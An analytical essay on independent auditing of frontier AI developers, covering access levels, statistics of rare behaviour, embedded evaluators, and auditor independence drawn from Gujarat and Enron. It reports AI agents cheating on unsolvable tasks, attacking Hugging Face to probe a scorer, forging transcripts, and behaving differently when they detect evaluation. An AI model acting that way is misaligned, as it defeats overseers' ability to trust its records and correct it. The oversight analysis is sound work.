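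If a public model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter has blocked it. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and they should also test the safeguards.

Testing models with their safeguards off carries risks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on OpenAI models with the filters off and internet access on, to better simulate a real attack. OpenAI later included these tests in an account of incidents during outside evaluations. In another case, the testing company Irregular meant to isolate the models but misconfigured the environment, leaving them with internet access.

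Access to internals means access to a model's weights and the activity inside it as it works. An auditor with this access can investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming, or retrain it slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears. Training data and training records help show whether the company has been accidentally rewarding bad behaviour. A tester who sees only the model's answers may notice that it cheats, but will struggle to trace the cheating to its source in training.

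Logs and incident records show what models did outside formal testing, but they are useful only if someone can search them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of the scanned transcripts for closer review and in August found an incident from January. An outside auditor without those transcripts would have had little chance of finding it.

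Models can also corrupt the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had forged parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined from the Hugging Face incident, making one command look like another. All the forgeries the investigators found were small experiments, but they undermine the assumption in AAL-3 that the monitoring works, because an honest company could unknowingly hand over false logs.

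A company's staff can explain what its records mean. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people, so an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

Interviews and internal papers can also show how much evidence supports a confident claim. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and it had surveyed staff about the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said Anthropic should make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the question about replacing such a researcher. One missing answer may not change the conclusion, but readers should know about it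 when the safety case includes a survey.

Board papers show what the people in charge knew and how they used their powers, which model testing cannot reveal. Not For Private Gain gives few details about the two requests for a delay made by OpenAI's safety committee. The minutes might explain those requests and show whether anyone warned the committee about the agents before July.

### Why more testing is not enough

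Even a tester with full access to a model can miss rare behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p of appearing in one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With 1,000 runs, the chance is below 10 percent.

Thirty thousand runs are affordable when each one is a short question. If each were a long agent task costing, say, $10, the total would be $300,000, and the company might change the model a week later. If customers started five million such tasks a day, the behaviour would still occur about 500 times a day.

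The calculation assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. A tester who notices it only half the time needs about 60,000 runs. Missed cases are a realistic worry, since Wijk and colleagues found several forged transcripts that their search with AI models had missed.

The runs must also be independent, which the July runs were not. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and within a few hours of the first message more than 50 of them were using the improvised message board. A tester could have run 30,000 isolated agents without seeing any of this coordination. The result would have been accurate for isolated agents but badly misleading about what OpenAI was running.

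Testing is harder when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. The tester then needs ten times as many runs, about 300,000, to have the same chance of seeing the behaviour. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal it.

There is some evidence that models adapt in this way. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic warned investors Claude might change its behaviour when it detects or infers that it is being evaluated. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer supposed employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone.

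Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this does not help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor therefore needs both tests to look for dangers in advance and logs of ordinary use to check whether the tests were realistic. Training records can also help, because they do not depend on how the model behaves in front of an auditor.

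### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation that Wijk and colleagues published in August 2026 is the best public example of what access can achieve. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or its plans to prevent another. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

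OpenAI gave the outside reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The reviewers also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

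This evidence let the investigators explain the motive for the attack, which testing the models from outside would have been very unlikely to reveal. Some of the hacking exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and within hours worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool.

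Broader access also let the investigators correct mistakes. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and the investigators learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised hundreds of others.

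They checked whether the larger set was complete instead of taking OpenAI's word for it. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. This is a good example of verification because they could use the messages to check the transcripts.

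The investigators still depended heavily on OpenAI. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. OpenAI also raised their usage limits tenfold over the three visits and removed filters that had blocked the analysis. The investigators took no payment, but without this help they could have read only a small part of the evidence.

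The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They reported no sign that it covered for the attackers, but they said it made errors that they failed to catch for some time. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly in six days.

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the investigation reached something close to AAL-2 for one event, because the investigators questioned the staff and drew their main conclusions from direct evidence. It did not reach even AAL-1 for OpenAI as a whole, because it lasted six days and left out the company's safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews, and the ability to run every model involved, and could take weeks or months.

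Brundage and colleagues guessed, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. Wijk and colleagues' bill for computing credits also casts doubt on those estimates, since it reached $400,000 in six days, excluding salaries. Auditors who must read the work of thousands of agents may need far larger budgets.

### Outside researchers inside OpenAI and Anthropic

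An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators for Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire builds tools for examining models' internals.

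ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI may share depending on the assessment, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with researchers. Each team receives only some of this, though the full list is much more than a tester of the public product gets. The levels in this table are estimates based on Brundage and colleagues' criteria.

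| Team | What it examines | Main limits | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; selected models and data; pre-approved staff | AAL-2 for four specific claims |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run | AAL-2 for that run |
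| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and documents | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None, because it is closer to consulting than to auditing |
| Six researchers at Anthropic | Internal systems and safety practices | A small team, and Anthropic may redact some of what it publishes | AAL-2, if the team uses its access fully |

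Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will follow OpenAI's models through training, testing and internal use. The team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Each answer would be weak evidence alone. If the tests provoke no subversion, for example, the training records can help show whether training rewarded it.

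METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it is a sensible place to look for agents that have learned to cheat. But OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A clean result would apply only to that run and would not show what other models were doing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is useful because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. Six weeks is short, but the two organisations intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat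 Embeds Good Evaluators*.

None of the four assessments is an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI as a company. For that, auditors would have to examine how OpenAI makes decisions and protects its systems, and interview people in security, policy and product teams as well as researchers. thezvi also points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A regulator checking whether OpenAI complies with its framework under SB 53 would therefore get only indirect help from the assessments.

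Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access also falls short of Altman's pledge. She says that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

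OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the interview list. A company has a fair reason to want some order in these interviews, since an assessor could mistake an employee's guess for a fact.

But the people with the most to tell an auditor may be those whom managers would not choose. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the company was right to fire them, their former colleagues may now hesitate to approach an assessor if a manager would know about it.

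Anthropic's arrangement is broader on paper. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices that employees have. This reduces the risk that the company steers them towards the parts it understands best. It is also close to the standard METR proposed in October, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes as the access an employee studying similar questions would have.

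Six people can't investigate everything they are allowed to see. Chiodo argues that an audit team can audit a role in the development team only if it has an expert for that role. Even employee-level access has gaps, because most employees don't read board minutes or see how the company divides all its computing power. AAL-3 would require both kinds of information, a commitment of several years, and funding from a source other than Anthropic.

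### Trade secrets, theft and dangerous detail

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property. These concerns are real. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and an auditor is another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a copy of a frontier model's weights on METR's computers would have been much more valuable to them.

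The best way to guard against theft is to have auditors examine the evidence where it is held. They can work at the company's offices on devices it supplies and monitors, so that no files leave the building. OpenAI has chosen an on-site environment for its assessors. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an auditor can run tests without seeing the model's weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried enclaves, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

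An auditor who works on the company's machines protects the company's secrets better than their own. If staff can see which tests the auditor runs, they can prepare the next model for them. The company should therefore be able to check that no files leave its machines, but not to read the auditor's questions. The enclaves are partly meant to make this possible.

Trade secrets are harder to contain because an auditor can remember a good idea without copying a file. The risk is greater when one organisation assesses several rivals, as METR does. Companies already handle this problem in mergers with "clean teams", whose members may read a competitor's confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. Nondisclosure agreements and penalties for leaks also help. Splitting the evidence among several auditors would limit what any one of them could reveal, but someone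 would still have to see enough of it to notice when parts that look safe separately are dangerous together.

Only a small audience should see dangerous details. A report can state that a model can design a working attack on a hospital's network and leave out the attack itself. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a redacted version.

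Letting a company redact a public report does much less damage than letting it withhold evidence from the auditor. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers lost some ability to check the conclusions, but the investigators had seen the originals. They also stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

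Apollo has similar protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Amodei made the same promise about unfavourable findings at Anthropic. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, while the lawyer Lilian Edwards warns that redactions will be political and commercial decisions. Their suspicion is reasonable, but banning all redaction would probably make companies share less with the auditors.

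Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. In the Hugging Face investigation, however, AI summaries were often wrong or left out the most important findings, even when people could read the originals. An auditor with only the summary would have no way to find the mistakes.

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Apollo's agreement allows a mild form of this. Its team can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, but the team may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Even assessors with no legal right to the evidence can refuse to vouch for what they have not seen. If OpenAI refused to let Apollo interview the people who restart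 tests after an incident, Apollo should conclude that OpenAI's account of those decisions was unverified, not that it had found no problems with them.

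## Whether a paid auditor can be independent

A developer might not rehire an auditor who refuses to vouch for it. An auditor is independent if it can report bad news without losing much. Its independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who controls publication, and where its staff have worked and hope to work next. An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but it works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it.

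### When the auditor and the company collude

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a principal who wants a job done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. In AI oversight these are roughly the public, the developer and the auditor.

An agent whose job is easy wants the principal to think it is hard, so that the agent can do less work for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide that proof but can't forge it. If the principal's ignorance is worth $1 million to the agent, the agent will pay up to $1 million for the supervisor's silence, and the supervisor will accept unless the principal offers at least as much for the proof. The principal therefore has to make that offer or reduce what the agent gains from the silence. Tirole shows that the principal can do at least as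 well with a contract that removes the incentive to collude as by tolerating collusion, though such a contract costs more than one with a supervisor who is honest anyway.

A developer can influence an evaluator without offering money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may avoid findings that would put those relations at risk. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing power it receives give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This pressure can matter even if nobody proposes a corrupt deal, since both sides know that a harsh report could jeopardize the evaluator's access.

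Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's safeguards don't work. If it reports the fault, it loses a $10 million contract. If it hides the fault, it keeps the contract but has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and having to pay a penalty. An auditor that cares only about money reports the fault only if a tenth of the penalty is more than $10 million, so the penalty must exceed $100 million. If being caught also cost the auditor the contract, the penalty would still have to exceed $90 million.

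Few AI auditors could pay that much. At the start of 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Shavell's point about injurers with few assets applies to auditors too. An auditor with $20 million can lose no more than that, so the chance of discovery would have to exceed one half to deter it.

Reducing the $10 million that the auditor would lose by reporting the fault may work better. If it would lose only $1 million, a $10 million penalty is enough. If someone other than the developer pays the same fee whatever the auditor finds, and the developer can't dismiss the auditor, even a tiny penalty will do.

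The example leaves out conscience and reputation, both of which favour honesty. Many evaluators could presumably earn more at a developer, so they evidently care about something besides money. But the example also assumes a clear fault and a clear lie. An auditor under pressure is more likely to describe a fault mildly, or to agree not to test the part of the system where the faults probably are, and the chance of being punished for either is much lower than one in ten.

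The state could also pay auditors a bounty for every fault they prove, as the principal does in Tirole's model to outbid any bribe from the agent. This works in the model because nobody can forge proof. But experts can disagree about whether a strange transcript shows deception or confusion, so a bounty would give AI auditors a reason to report ambiguous cases as deception.

### The trial in Gujarat

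The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required certain polluting factories to submit yearly reports from environmental auditors. The factories chose and paid these auditors, who measured the pollution and reported it to the state regulator.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new rules made several changes at once:

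- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of factories and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' results.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors had invented them.

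Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had been polluting most. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, when someone other than the factory chose, paid and checked them. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore can't explain the result.

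The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got all of them together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeated measurements, or the other way round.

Much of this would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, an agreed limit for each pollutant, and auditors who could do each other's jobs. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and the few teams able to examine them specialise in different things, so a random draw could assign biologists to investigate a hacking incident. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement a few weeks later, but two honest teams could study the same model and disagree. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and its regulator could close a factory, whereas frontier developers can still turn down an auditor they don't like.

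The repeated measurements would carry over to AI audits better than they first appear to, because a second team could reread a random fifth of the transcripts behind an auditor's conclusions without repeating the whole investigation. If this raised the chance of exposing a concealed fault from 10 to 25 percent, the penalty needed to deter concealment in the $10 million example would fall from $100 million to $40 million.

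### Enron and the overseer of auditors

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A few weeks later Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house specialist, from Enron matters. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Enron had complained about him. Enron went bankrupt that December.

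The Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, a firm with about $9 billion in annual revenue. Clients left, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

By the reasoning in the $10 million example, Andersen should have been honest. With $52 million at stake and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a penalty above $520 million should have been enough to deter it, and Andersen stood to lose far more. One likely explanation is that the partners on the Enron account and the firm as a whole had different interests. Losing Enron would have badly hurt the partners in Houston, while Andersen's collapse fell on some 85,000 employees, most of whom had never done any work for Enron. An audit firm's size and reputation protect the public only if the people who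 write the report have reason to care about preserving the firm.

When Enron collapsed, American audit firms mostly supervised themselves, partly by reviewing each other. Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen within about a month of Enron's bankruptcy. This is a poor precedent for Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese AI developers could review each other's models, reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Rival developers might be harsher than fellow accountants, but they would have a motive to exaggerate faults and steal ideas.

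The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of listed companies under an outside overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a nonprofit corporation that sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work, and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget, which is funded mostly by a levy on listed companies. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

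Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors but moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors, who still work for the company. So the reform mainly raised the chance of discovery and removed the consulting income, rather than breaking the link between auditor and client as the Gujarat trial did.

There is some evidence that this helped. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the PCAOB had begun inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But in 2023 the board's inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the share across all audits is presumably lower.

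The overseer needs independent staff too. A PCAOB employee who joined the audit firm KPMG in 2015 brought confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used such information to tidy up old files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. Southern Water's staff had similarly taken advantage of knowing beforehand which sewage samples would count.

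Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. AI evaluators still have no such body, and they negotiate their terms with the developer in each contract.

### Working on the developer's terms

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall and narrowed its assessment, but it had little power to make OpenAI wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change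 this.

Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn, describes the same problem in a statement quoted by thezvi. Balesni recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them the same access as an employee.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their access quite well, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Losing METR would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a public quarrel would also hurt METR by ending its access.

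### Who may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

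Both companies rejected part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved a right of approval only over reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

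Anthropic published its terms ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those on the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. The top tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only evaluator on it. On the upper two tiers, Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly dispute. For METR, the redactions must fall into narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

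A company's right to approve reports does more harm than a right to redact them, because the public may never learn that a blocked report existed. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Even if every published report is honest, the public sees seven reports, only two of them critical, and reasonably but wrongly concludes that most assessments go well.

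The tiers also give new evaluators a reason to be agreeable. SecureBio, which is on the lowest tier, is reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the review. An unproven evaluator may well deserve less trust with secrets, but Anthropic will be judging SecureBio's reliability just after SecureBio has reviewed part of Anthropic's report.

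Editing can soften a report without removing any of its findings. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators say their main conclusions stayed the same. That is reassuring about the facts, but many readers, including busy legislators, will remember the tone and the first page.

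Developers need some way to keep a working attack or a training secret out of the published report. An opinion piece in Financial Express offers a sensible compromise in which the company may correct errors and supply evidence, but an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The report would still record that the parties disagreed. The arrangement would be a small burden, and the company would no longer decide which facts about itself are too dangerous to publish.

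### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended.

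Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments, but that no settled system exists yet and the work is urgent. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem in the announcement.

Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation, but the two companies also do other business together. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt the company's AI, and NPR found that the press releases did not address this possible conflict. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. One condition was that evaluators should have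 no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, which Accenture plainly does not meet.

Accenture could afford a $100 million penalty, but it may have much more to lose than a $10 million contract. If its whole relationship with Anthropic were worth $500 million, an invented figure, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion at the same one-in-ten chance of discovery.

Accenture has a real incentive to be honest, because it has thousands of other clients, and those that run Claude on its advice would be furious if it had hidden a danger from them. Andersen had a very similar incentive, since its thousands of clients depended on its good name. Accenture would be less likely to repeat Andersen's mistake if the staff evaluating Claude gained nothing from the company's sales of Claude-based services and if their managers could not move them off the work after a complaint.

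Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. METR, which is paid from other sources, could notice something that Accenture played down. This protection is only partial, because both evaluators work at Anthropic's invitation.

### Evaluators' ties to the laboratories

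METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donors, but critics have questioned its donors and personal ties instead. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and the dates support this. The marriage would matter more in any later investigation of OpenAI.

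METR itself has disclosed that it also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules that bind accountants. NPR reports that METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

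*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has set out conditions for embedded evaluation. Bak-Coleman finds the same people involved in several of these organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman also says that many members have grown with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

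A more serious allegation is that Anthropic's success indirectly funds METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not verify this claim. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, says it did not receive the shares.

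Moskovitz's reply addresses personal enrichment but not the conflict Bass describes, because a foundation can also want its investments to rise. Protos cites an estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 1 percent fall in the price would cost the owner of such a stake up to $77 million. By comparison, METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. These sums are large enough to matter if the link is real, though there is no evidence that a donor has tried to influence a METR report. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing which of its large donors hold shares in AI developers.

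The ties could bias evaluators in either direction. Friendship or the hope of a job might make a report milder, while a strong prior belief that AI will end in catastrophe might make it harsher. These biases may not cancel out.

Evaluators and companies reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to examine one. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This is true, and it limits how strict the rules can sensibly be, but it does not excuse conflicts that are easy to avoid, such as assigning an evaluator to assess a spouse's organisation.

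An evaluator's owners may also hope that the developer will buy their company. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in its favour, but any evaluator whose founders would welcome such an offer has far more than $10 million at stake.

### Changing what the auditor stands to lose

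Reformers have suggested several remedies for these conflicts, which work on different parts of the $10 million example.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A shared fund pays the auditor | The developer can still refuse to have the auditor back |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer can't choose or dismiss the auditor | Few teams are qualified, and the regulator may have favourites |
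| Rotation | The auditor has less future income to protect near the end of its term | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff can't move straight between auditor and developer | They shrink a small pool of experts |

Pooling fees does little to solve the payment problem if the developer still picks the auditor. Even when a fund pays, an auditor that reports a fault will lose its next $10 million fee, just as before. The Gujarat trial changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources for a fund, including a levy on the industry, insurers, and businesses that use AI in risky settings, but they recommend none of them because the evidence is so thin. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic's expected $1 billion works out at $200 million a year, enough for twenty audits at $10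 million each.

Having a regulator assign auditors removes more of their fear of displeasing developers. The regulator could match specialists to the risk, exclude teams with serious conflicts of interest, and choose at random among the rest. But there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to an estimate reported by NPR, so sometimes there would be one qualified team or none. Developers would also keep some influence, since an assigned auditor may still want free computing credits and friendly explanations from their staff.

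Under rotation, the penalty needed to keep an auditor honest falls as the term runs out. Suppose the $10 million contract pays $2 million a year for five years and can't be renewed. An auditor who finds a fault on the first day could lose the full $10 million by reporting it, so the penalty for hiding it must still exceed $100 million. At the start of the fifth year only $2 million is left to lose, and a penalty above $20 million is enough. The auditor also knows the company best by then.

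A new auditor starts with almost no knowledge of the company. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company than later. The European Union nevertheless makes most listed companies change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. The United States requires only the people in charge of the audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. The American rule looks better for AI because the audit organisation keeps its knowledge of the developer, and there are few such organisations to rotate between.

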